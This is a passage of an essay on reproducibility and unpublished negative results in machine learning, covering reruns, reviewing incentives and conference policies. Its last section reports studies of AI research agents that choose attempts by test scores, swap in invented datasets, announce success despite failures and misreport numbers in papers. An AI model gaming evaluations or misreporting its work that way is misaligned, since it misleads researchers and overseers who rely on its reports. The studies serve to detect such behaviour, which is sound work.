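The longest-running organised effort to rerun published experiments is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Volunteers, many of them students on university courses, choose a paper from a leading conference, test its main claims and write a report. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, and colleagues launched it in 2018 for papers submitted to one conference, and later editions covered most major conferences. Reviewers assess the reports, and accepted ones used to appear in *ReScience C*, a journal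 for replications, and more recently in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton University in August 2025.

Each edition has produced at most a few dozen accepted reports, while the conferences it covers publish thousands of papers a year. Volunteers also tend to choose papers with available code and modest computing needs. The reports are useful for judging individual papers, but they can't show what share of machine-learning results could be reproduced.

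AI agents could greatly reduce the work of rerunning experiments. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that extracts the experimental claims from a paper, plans how to test them and runs the code. Its agents planned 167 tests of papers that ICML, a leading conference, had selected for special presentation. Only 19 (14%) of the 132 tests they were able to run produced the published number.

The other 113 published numbers are not necessarily wrong. *ReproBridge* (2026) tested agents on 36 papers, first with the code and data as released and then with improved versions. With every paper weighted equally, the agents' success rate rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the AI model. The published results had not changed, so at least some of the earlier failures came from how the authors had packaged their work.

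### A laboratory publishes its own failure

In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published unfavourable results about sparse autoencoders, a tool it had worked on for some time. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity inside a language model into many separate features, in the hope that each will match an idea people can recognise. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the tool helps with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

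Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity, performed better than detectors built on the autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of message that had not appeared in training. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap, but the probes still performed better.

The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved to other approaches. It did not call them useless, and results on one task can't settle how useful they are for others, such as exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for. The report gave other researchers a reason to include the probe, which takes little compute, in their comparisons. Because the team had the skill and motivation to make sparse autoencoders work, poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the result than it would be in an outsider's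 rerun.

### Why did the gain shrink?

A published gain can shrink because of a weak baseline, luck, changed conditions, or selective reporting. Reruns are best at detecting weak baselines. If the new method scores about as well as its developers reported but the tuned baseline scores much higher, the original comparison was unfair. This is largely what happened with the optimizers and in fluid simulation.

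Researchers can fairly easily recognise a lucky result if they use enough random seeds. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models that interpret recordings of brain activity. On one dataset, extra training appeared to lower a model's score by 0.060 with a single seed, but over five seeds it raised the score by an average of 0.059, with an uncertainty of 0.075. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a method in which a language model learns from its own answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. In either case, researchers who stopped after the first seed could have published the wrong conclusion in good faith.

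When a rerun doesn't reproduce a published gain, it is hard to rule out changed conditions as the cause. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical tests on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME score varied by up to eight points even though they averaged over several seeds. For commercial models, the original conditions may no longer exist.

Selective reporting is the hardest cause to establish, because the evidence is in runs that the authors didn't publish. Suppose a method gained five points in the paper and one in the rerun. The rerun would look the same whether the authors ran the method once and got lucky or ran it ten times and published the best result. For OpenRS, Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original AIME 2024 score as based on 32 answers per question, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference, but the rerun doesn't show what caused it.

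Researchers can sometimes detect selection from released code. Podstawski found that one team's program chose its settings by their scores on the test questions. Repeating that procedure on three simpler methods raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most. In that case, selection could explain only a small gain, although its effect on the team's full system might be different.

Researchers also tend to rerun claims they already doubt. Lee and colleagues list critical reruns in about a dozen subfields, but those subfields are not a random sample. So gains probably disappear more often in published reruns than they would across machine learning as a whole.

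### Can progress be real if so many gains are not?

AI models have improved quickly, but many published improvements could still be exaggerated. A weak baseline exaggerates the difference between two methods without changing what the better one can do. PiSSA still reached 20.7% in the rerun, but LoRA did surprisingly well at 20.5%. Developers can also ignore most proposed methods. Wen and colleagues note that few of the new optimizers had spread to large-scale training, with Muon the main exception. Models can improve through more computing power, better data and the minority of new methods that work.

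To measure overall progress, researchers have to combine many benchmarks, because each one soon saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

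score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope, α, describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, enough to take a model from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The method doesn't assume that newer models are better, so the steady rise comes from the scores themselves. GPT-4 from March 2023 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 from 2025 has 2.65.

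Exaggerated scores alone probably don't explain this rise. If developers overstated every score by the same two points, the trend would barely change. To create the trend, they would have to exaggerate more each year on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI also ran some of the tests itself, although other scores came from outside sources whose methods varied. The estimates explain 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the length of software tasks that models can complete.

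Models may have seen some of the index's test questions in training, and a single number can't show that a model is better at programming than at interpreting images. Google DeepMind, which develops models itself, paid for the work and employs two of its five authors. One of them, Samuel Albanie, also co-wrote *A Sober Look*. The two papers don't contradict each other, since models improved quickly while several published methods for improving them did little.

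The rise has continued. Epoch AI, which now publishes the index on a different scale, estimated in September 2026 that the record had been growing by about 14 points a year for two years. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, five points above the previous best.

### Failures can mislead too

Samuel Bowman (2022) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that many researchers in language technology had exaggerated models' failures, often as a well-meant reaction to hype. They cited a model's failure as if it applied to the whole field, although the model was old or had never been among the best.

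One of Bowman's main examples is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Later models did much better, but other researchers kept citing the result as evidence of what language models in general could not do. Bowman worried that such claims make researchers less credible when they warn about real harms, and leave people unprepared for more capable systems.

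Exaggerated success and exaggerated failure both mislead a reader who wants to know what a model can do. Exaggerated success may do more damage, because companies have far more money and reach than academic critics, but Bowman's argument doesn't depend on which is worse.

A negative result can also come from a simple mistake. Podstawski examined the code behind a study in which language models that read only the text of scientific papers classified fewer than 30% of them correctly. The study concluded that the links between the papers were enough without the text. But the released program attached most of the labels to the wrong papers. A basic classifier that Podstawski trained scored 29% with the same mismatched labels and 81% with the correct ones. Podstawski couldn't establish that this program had produced the published result, but if it had, the study's evidence against using the text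 would be invalid.

Since 2022, models have changed so quickly that even a correct and reproducible negative result soon goes out of date. For example, one study of security flaws found that GPT-3.5, with one set of instructions, detected vulnerable code with 51.8% accuracy. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the study, the median accuracy in 30 new runs was 52.3%. The result is reliable for GPT-3.5, but it is very weak evidence about the models available in late 2026.

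## Why do authors leave failures out, and what have reviewers and conferences changed?

Conferences ask reviewers to judge whether a paper is sound, original and significant. Originality and significance are hard to assess, but anyone can see which method has the highest score in a results table. Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers therefore treat performance as a stand-in for a paper's worth, and that researchers often abandon methods that don't win because they expect rejection. Karl and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened to some of their own papers, which gives them both experience of the problem and a personal stake in the argument.

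Even a mild preference for wins among reviewers can leave most losses unpublished. Suppose a researcher has one method that won and another that lost, and each would take two months to write up. If reviewers accept 30% of papers about wins and 20% of papers about losses, the researcher will write up the win first. By then another promising idea may be ready, and the researcher will put off the loss again. If this keeps happening, the researcher never submits the loss, even though reviewers accept losses two-thirds as often as wins.

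Competition gives researchers another reason to withhold negative results, since publishing a failure helps their rivals avoid repeating it. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which publishing negative results suits both researchers and society when competition is not too fierce, but not in a winner-takes-all race, such as one for a patent.

### How strong is the evidence?

Conference organisers have complained that reviewers favour papers that beat earlier results. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) list shortcuts that overworked reviewers take in language technology, including checking whether a paper beats the state of the art. The organisers of ACL, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *Reviewing Advice* (2021) that some reviewers had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art. These remarks come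 from people who see many reviews, but the remarks don't show how common the habit is.

In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) counted such reviewing shortcuts. They used GPT-4 to pick out suspect passages from 684 reviews written for ACL's reviewing system in 2022, and experienced reviewers then labelled 500 of the passages. The most common problem was a demand for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors. The labels also include "Results Negative" and "Not SOTA" (state of the art), according to a chart in University of Edinburgh (2025) teaching slides.

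Those two labels were not among the three most common, but this doesn't mean reviewers seldom penalise negative results. If authors rarely submit them, reviewers have few chances to object. Reviewers may also express the same objection in other ways. One wrote that the results with and without a technique overlapped, and added "This is not surprising." That reviewer was dismissing a neutral result, but the paper presents the comment as a complaint about unsurprising findings.

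A stronger test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one in which the method wins and one in which it loses. The available studies of machine-learning reviews are less direct. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined reviews for ICLR, another leading conference, and found that a paper's overall rating correlated most strongly with its contribution score, followed by its soundness score. This would support Karl and colleagues' argument if reviewers equate contribution with winning, but the correlation is not evidence that they do. The gap between published papers and preprints in the review of routing studies is also inconclusive.

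The evidence on authors' behaviour is clearer, but it comes from other fields. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation in which researchers did not write up roughly two-thirds of the null results, so rejection by journals can't explain why those results went unpublished. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if they had formed it beforehand. The estimated true rates were higher. Bell and Kampman suggest a similar survey of machine-learning researchers.

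The claim that career and funding pressures lead authors to leave failures out rests mainly on argument and anecdote. Karl and colleagues argue that people who must publish regularly will choose projects that are unlikely to fail and propose new methods rather than retest old ones. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had looked good only against a badly tuned baseline. The researcher reported this on Twitter but didn't write a paper, saying that the research community wouldn't value it.

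### Would publishing failures save time?

The main argument for publishing failures is that other researchers could avoid repeating them. Karl and colleagues give an example of duplicated work that succeeded, in which two teams independently developed the influential image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG at about the same time. When two teams fail in parallel and neither publishes, neither finds out about the other's work. A published failure might also prompt someone to fix the idea. For example, researchers noticed that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and a field now works on making networks more robust to such changes.

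Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make economic sense, because finding a report of a failure often took more effort than trying the idea again. Suppose five other teams would each spend four weeks on an idea that doesn't work, and that writing and reviewing a report of the first failure would take three weeks. If each team has a 10% chance of finding the report, it will save two weeks on average, less than the three weeks spent on it. If the chance rises to 50%, it will save ten weeks.

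Language models can search a large literature quickly, so Lee thinks the second case is now more realistic. But teams also have to believe the report. If only half the teams that find it believe it, the saving falls from ten weeks to five. Lee has not tested whether a larger record of failures would save researchers time, but proposes experiments to test whether such records help language models predict the results of clinical trials.

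Lee also cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions. It is harder to record why a machine-learning method did worse than another method than to record a failed reaction, since a chemist can list the ingredients, conditions and result in a standard form.

### Which failures are informative?

Poor tuning or a programming mistake can make a good method lose. Karl and colleagues argue that a win can also depend on lucky settings or carefully chosen datasets, so the remedy in both cases is a better experiment. This argument is only partly convincing. A win shows that a method can work in at least one setting, but a loss is a reason for others to drop the method only if it would still lose after reasonable changes to the settings. For example, PiSSA clearly lost to ordinary LoRA at one learning rate, but the two performed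 about equally at their best settings.

Lee's three types of failure help to separate these cases. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Example | Value to other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed method | A program attached the labels to the wrong test items | Useful if others are likely to make the same mistake |
| Sound null result | The method tied with an equally well-tuned baseline on a test large enough to detect a useful gain | Almost always useful |
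| Ambiguous | The method lost at the only learning rate the team tried | Low until someone investigates further |

The first two verdicts come from Lee, who gives no rule for ambiguous failures. But the PiSSA example shows why such failures have little value on their own.

A team can often turn an ambiguous failure into a sound null result, but it takes a lot of work. Testing two methods at ten learning rates with three random seeds each takes 60 training runs instead of two. Few researchers will do the other 58 runs to confirm that an idea they have given up on doesn't work.

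Lee's scheme also depends on people agreeing on which type a failure is. *LazyReview* shows how hard such labelling can be. Its first two annotators had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team rewrote the instructions and added examples, agreement rose to 0.52, and a new group of annotators reached 0.48.

### Would weak reports swamp reviewers?

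There are far more ways to fail than to succeed, and Lee warns that a flood of careless reports of failure could be worse than the current underreporting. Reviewers are already short of time. Lee cites figures showing that submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. The main track of NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If authors had submitted one extra paper about a failure for every ten of those submissions, the conference would have had about 2,200 more papers to review, requiring more than 8,600 reviews at four per paper.

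Karl and colleagues answer several objections by saying that a healthy review process would filter out weak papers. This assumes there are enough good reviewers, and a shortage of them is part of the problem. Their suggested requirements for the papers themselves are more persuasive. They say a paper about a failed new method should have a surprising result, explain why the method failed, and come with usable code. These requirements would rule out most obvious failures.

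Authors could also report failures in papers that reviewers have to read anyway. Karl and colleagues point to a 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi on a popular system for detecting objects in images, which includes a short section on changes that didn't help. Karl and colleagues would encourage such sections but not reward them, because a reward might tempt authors to invent failures. They also suggest asking competition winners what they tried first, since winners will be publishing a paper anyway and have little to lose by admitting failures. The organisers of iWildCam 2022, a wildlife-image competition, encouraged participants to share surprising negative results.

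Such sections add little work for reviewers, but they cover only the failures of projects that eventually succeeded. A project that never produced a successful method still has no paper in which to report its failures.

### Advice and checklists

ACL has tried for years to make reviewers more receptive to negative results. In 2010 it had a separate *Review form for LONG NEGATIVE RESULT research papers*. In 2021 it advised reviewers not to reject a paper solely for results below the state of the art, or accept one solely for results above it.

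Also in 2021, ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by several language-technology conferences, added to its guidelines a list of 14 shortcuts that it told reviewers to avoid. For example, reviewers should not dismiss a finding as unsurprising, since many findings look obvious only in retrospect. ACL (2023) required every paper to include a limitations section and asked reviewers not to penalise authors for writing a thorough one.

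There is limited evidence on whether this advice works. According to Purkayastha and colleagues, shortcuts of this kind made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at ACL 2023. The advice had clearly not eliminated the habit, but without a comparable figure from before 2021, we can't tell whether it had become less common. The figure also relies on reports from authors, who have an interest in blaming reviewers.

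In a small experiment, Purkayastha and colleagues asked people to rewrite reviews and pointed out the lazy passages to some of them. Judges found that group's rewrites more thorough and more useful than the others. The experiment did not test whether papers with negative results would get better scores.

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors had to state whether they had reported error bars and the computing power their experiments used. The guidance said they should also disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of failed experiments they left out. They could do this without saying what had failed. Authors could also answer "no" to a question if they explained why.

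Bell and Kampman praise machine-learning checklists but point out that the checklists' requirements are never binding, whereas some psychology journals reject papers that fall short. They also describe a journal where the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39% after it began awarding them badges. A badge works well for data because anyone can check whether the data are there, but it is harder to check whether authors have reported every experiment.

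### A journal that does not require a win

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has changed the criteria reviewers apply. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* base acceptance on whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the paper's claims, and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. A paper can meet both criteria without showing that its method outperforms others.

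The journal's *Acceptance Criteria* also let authors either run more experiments or reduce their claims when reviewers find a gap between the claims and the evidence. The invented method from earlier in this report gained on two of eight benchmarks and lost on two, which would not support a claim of general improvement. Its authors could still publish if they claimed only that it helps on certain kinds of task, showed the losses, and convinced reviewers that somebody would be interested in the findings.

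That last condition still lets reviewers dismiss a failure that doesn't interest them. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who chose TMLR because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, but had to argue hard against reviewers' indifference before the journal accepted the paper. One anecdote can't show how the journal usually treats such work, but it does suggest that the interest criterion can bring back some of the bias that the evidence criterion removes.

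TMLR papers can now get some of the visibility of conference papers. Of the 88 papers that NeurIPS (2026) selected for its journal track, 64 came from TMLR. The selection covers all kinds of research, so the count is only weak evidence of how negative results are treated.

### Workshops for negative results

The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", held at NeurIPS, presents unexpected negative results from across machine learning. Its 2023 edition was about how large general-purpose models fail. "Insights from Negative Results in NLP" does the same for language technology. It asks for failures that matter for future research, expose problems with methods, or correct common misunderstandings. Both workshops therefore look for instructive failures and don't accept every negative result.

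Karl and colleagues call the workshops promising first steps, but consider one or two events a year too few for the whole field. They don't measure whether the workshops have changed what authors submit elsewhere. A workshop paper usually counts for less in a researcher's career than one at the main conference, so authors have less reason to spend months on it. Among earlier outlets, an online journal for interesting negative results had published little in the years before 2024, and a special issue on unexpected results in a data-mining magazine had no successor.

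### Deciding before the results are in

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, planned experiments and analysis plan before they run anything, so readers can later compare the paper with the plan. If a preregistered plan for the invented paper had listed all eight benchmarks, anyone could have seen that four were missing from the main table.

A registered report goes further, because a journal makes its decision at the planning stage:

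1. The authors submit the research question, the hypotheses and the methods.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the methods can answer it.
3. If the journal accepts the plan, the authors run the experiments.
4. The journal publishes the paper whether the results are positive or negative.

The best-known evidence for registered reports is the psychology comparison by Scheel and co-authors mentioned earlier, in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. With samples of this size, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

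Attributing the whole gap to unpublished studies would be a mistake. If both groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses, and the true rate of positive results was 44% for both, researchers would have completed about 218 studies for every 96 positive papers in the ordinary literature. About 122 of those studies would have had negative results, and only four of these would have appeared in print, leaving about 97% missing.

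The true share is probably lower, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Nobody randomly assigned researchers to a format, although Lee calls the study a controlled test. Researchers who doubt a hypothesis, or who want to recheck a shaky finding, have more reason to choose a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. Some ordinary papers may also have started with negative results that became positive after the authors tried other analyses. The format would have prevented that bias too, but unpublished studies would not have caused it.

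Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration at several workshops, including one at NeurIPS. Karl and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had not caught on, partly because research moves fast and researchers want to stay flexible. Bell and Kampman note that even in psychology, people dispute whether preregistration suits computational modeling, where much of the work is exploring settings. They suggest registering the tuning procedure instead of the final settings, or exploring first and registering a separate final test. Registered reports would also give authors feedback before they spend money on computing, but a review that takes several months could leave a team comparing its method with an outdated language model.

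An easier alternative to registered reports is to hide finished results from reviewers. Gencoglu and colleagues proposed such results-blind reviews for deep learning, though they accepted that conferences have too few good reviewers to use them for every paper. Karl and colleagues suggest a similar process in which authors first submit the idea and the experimental set-up, and add the results only after a first decision, so that the results can't influence it. But authors who already know their results could still choose not to submit negative ones. Only a decision made before the experiment, as in a registered report, removes that choice.

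### The new category at NeurIPS

In April 2026 NeurIPS made negative results an official category in its main track. Under *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, authors choose one of five types, including "Negative Results" for papers whose main purpose is to understand a negative result. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret its criteria according to the type, and nobody can change the type after submission.

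The conference's reviewing guidelines for 2026 require authors to support a negative result with deeper analysis, such as careful experiments or a proof, and not just report that an experiment turned out worse than hoped. The result must also change how researchers approach an important question and contradict something that many people believe. Authors don't have to solve the problem they found.

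These rules address the worry about a flood of weak reports, and would exclude most of Lee's ambiguous failures. They also exclude most papers in which a new method simply lost to a baseline. NeurIPS gives two earlier papers as examples of the category, and neither reports such a loss. One proves that a risk score generally can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other shows that the usual explanations for why statistical models work on new data can't account for neural networks. NeurIPS directs some other negative results elsewhere. For example, it would place a critical study of medical AI in its evaluations and datasets track, because the study is mainly about testing.

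Requiring negative results to be surprising can also make them more likely to be wrong. Suppose researchers test 100 widely held beliefs, of which ten are false. If they correctly reject 80% of the false beliefs and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones, they will produce eight correct refutations and four or five mistaken ones. More than a third of the surprising negative results would be wrong. The demand for deeper analysis should reduce that share, as long as reviewers have time to enforce it.

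It is too early to judge the category, since the conference opens on 6 December 2026.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to have a separate track for papers that challenge published research. Their proposal, which appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, is mainly about correcting false or misleading claims. It is also relevant to selective reporting, because critics who rerun a comparison often find unfavorable results that the original authors missed or left out.

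Some researchers argue that conferences have no good way to correct the record. A journal can correct or retract a paper, but most large conferences leave that decision to the authors. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks what they write. Formal critiques can also get little attention. One in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Critics also disputed a paper on protecting private data that won an award at a leading conference in 2022, saying its method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline.

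Under the proposal, reviewers would judge how influential the criticised work is and whether the critique is rigorous, constructive and about something substantial. The original authors could respond during the review, and the conference would link the critique to their paper. The track would accept reports of failed reruns and papers arguing that a reproducible result doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

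Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections to a special track for critiques. The first is that good critiques already get into the main track, and one of the early reruns described above, on Atari-playing programs, won an award. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of work they don't know, or have ties to the work being criticized. The second is that a special track would encourage petty or hostile papers, which the review criteria are meant to prevent. The third is that critics can be wrong. One team reported that a defence against manipulated images didn't work, then found errors in its experiments and had to revise its claims.

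Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, as they admit, and several of them have written critiques that would suit the new track. They also say that conferences can't fix ordinary peer review partly because qualified reviewers are scarce. The new track would need reviewers from the same pool, and checking a critique properly means understanding two papers. Still, it would probably attract far fewer submissions than the main track, and its reviewers could concentrate on influential claims.

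No major machine-learning conference appears to have adopted a track under that name by December 2026. The closest equivalent is the NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track, which hosts the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. In *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS calls a careful failure to reproduce a result just as valuable as a confirmation. The table compares the proposal with NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026).

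| Proposed refutations track | NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track |
|---|---|
| Covers any substantial challenge to published work | Covers whether published claims can be reproduced and apply more widely |
| Uses review criteria written for critiques | Requires acceptance by TMLR first, then a brief check that the paper fits |
| Lets the original authors respond during review | The call has no such rule |
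| Links each critique to the original paper | The call has no such rule |
| Has the same standing as other conference tracks | Authors present at the conference, but their papers are not in its proceedings |

NeurIPS calls the track an experiment, and it is small. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, including two pairs that each examine the same original study. Some smaller conferences also have reproducibility tracks. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, a conference on search technology, requires a different team from the original one but doesn't require the reproduction to succeed. The *Second Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) from RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, invites authors to retest earlier work against other baselines. Weak baselines were one of the main problems that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found in that field in 2019.

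One of the 16 papers at NeurIPS is the critique that Schaeffer and colleagues wrote as a sample submission for their proposed track. They re-examined a 2024 paper on min-p sampling, a rule for choosing each word a language model writes, and argued that the evidence doesn't support the paper's central claim. ICLR had chosen the original for an oral presentation, which it gives to few papers. The critique went through TMLR's ordinary review and won one of the reproducibility track's Outstanding Paper Awards.

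## Do AI systems that write or summarise papers hide failures too?

AI agents can now plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper about the results. Each extra experiment takes little effort, so they can produce far more results than a paper has room for. The more attempts there are to choose from, the more luck inflates the best score. Many people also now read an AI summary before the paper, or instead of it, and the summary can leave out failures that the paper reports.

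### Choosing an attempt by its test score

*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, published in September 2025, examined two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both had to develop methods for classifying strings of symbols, a task the team invented so that it could not be in any model's training data. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose among versions of a method and save the test set for one final measurement. The team checked whether the systems were using the test score to choose instead.

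The researchers logged every trial and picked five attempts from each of 20 projects, choosing them so that all five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so the attempt with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test results would choose the same attempt as before. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

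| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The AI Scientist v2 chose the attempt with the worst validation score almost half the time. Caution about bugs doesn't explain this, though it might lead a careful researcher to also avoid an attempt that did well in validation and badly on the test, since the mismatch suggests a bug. The experiment is not evidence of an intent to deceive. Both systems pass test results to the step that picks a winner, and their developers could keep the scores from influencing the choice by withholding them until afterwards.

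The same study found less selection in its other tests. When two equally valid metrics disagreed, neither system consistently reported the more flattering one, although the order in which the instructions listed them affected the choice. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy benchmarks when it could see the best previous score on each, taking 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when those scores were hidden. In several runs it also replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, and the papers sometimes didn't mention this. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy, although the team had mislabelled enough of the supplied test set to limit any legitimate score to about 70% or 80%.

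People who use agents can add another round of selection by running an agent several times and keeping the best result. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the highest-scoring runs of AI coding agents were disproportionately ones that broke the task's rules. The agents' gains over the starting code also shrank by two-thirds on data from a later year.

### Declaring success too early

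*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with as little human help as possible, three of which failed. The agents repeatedly announced success when the results showed obvious failures, and drafts described the work as the "first ever" of its kind. In one case, the agents tested a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless.

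Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to agents judging experiments from report files that another agent had written during the run, without examining the raw logs. An optimistic report was therefore passed along as fact. Their account is qualitative and covers four projects, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) measures a similar habit in runs that other benchmarks had already logged. In one task, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results they interpreted as improvements had beaten the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. When the agents saw no improvement, they were almost always right, so nearly all their mistakes were optimistic. On a chip-design task with a hidden grader, the agents could barely tell which results were improvements, since 29%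 of the supposed improvements were real, but so were 20% of the results they had dismissed.

These are errors of judgement during the work, and an agent that believes its false result is not hiding a failure. InnovationEval, an Epoch AI study published in October 2026, offers a clearer case of selective reporting. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in InnovationEval trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch AI corrected for the selection.

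Agents can also present accurate numbers selectively. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer built into the process reran the work behind five first drafts and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them. But one abstract led with the largest of four estimates, and the draft omitted planned conditions that had given different results. Another presented a gain from adding extra data, even though scrambled versions of that data had produced equally large changes. The agent had written a rule for that situation before seeing the results, but didn't apply it. After the review, the agents added the missing conditions and withdrew the second claim, but nobody reviewed the final versions.

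### Real numbers in the wrong place

Studies of finished papers have found many false statements but less evidence of selective reporting. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra checked the 135 resulting papers against the agents' files. The agents had received the integrity rules in advance, and a paper failed if it broke any of them; 114 did. Ninety papers did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work that the agent had not completed.

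Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke these verdicts down by the type of rule.

| What the AI judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers can be traced to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper reports baselines honestly | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |

The last figure may be too low, because a judge can spot a missing result only by noticing a run that the paper doesn't mention. The verdicts also depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

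They then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The share was 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in those papers. One paper credited its new method with a score that the baseline had achieved. Another reported a single seed's result as the average of three seeds.

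Mistakes like these can overstate a method's performance, but they would count as selective reporting only if the agent had picked the values because they looked better. The labels record where each number came from, but not which method it favoured. Random mix-ups should hurt the new method about as often as they help it, so a useful next test would be to count how often the mistakes favoured each method.

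### Agents that gave up their best claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found almost the opposite of cherry-picking. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

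One agent, which was studying how to control a language model's persona, had planned to claim that trained traits carry over to new kinds of behaviour. It dropped the claim after an early test found no effect. Later it compared its method with a competing one under equal conditions, and the result overturned its new main claim too. The other agent had to design a way to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Its ideas failed one after another, and it wrote a paper about the negative result.

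Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its conclusion more compelling. Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered their survey expected the agents to cherry-pick or to keep reanalysing the data until something looked significant. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

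The papers reported their failures honestly, but the original authors scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as substantial findings. In this report's terms, they treated neutral results as negative ones. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work. Some of the collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was a kind of shortcut.

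### Why do the results differ?

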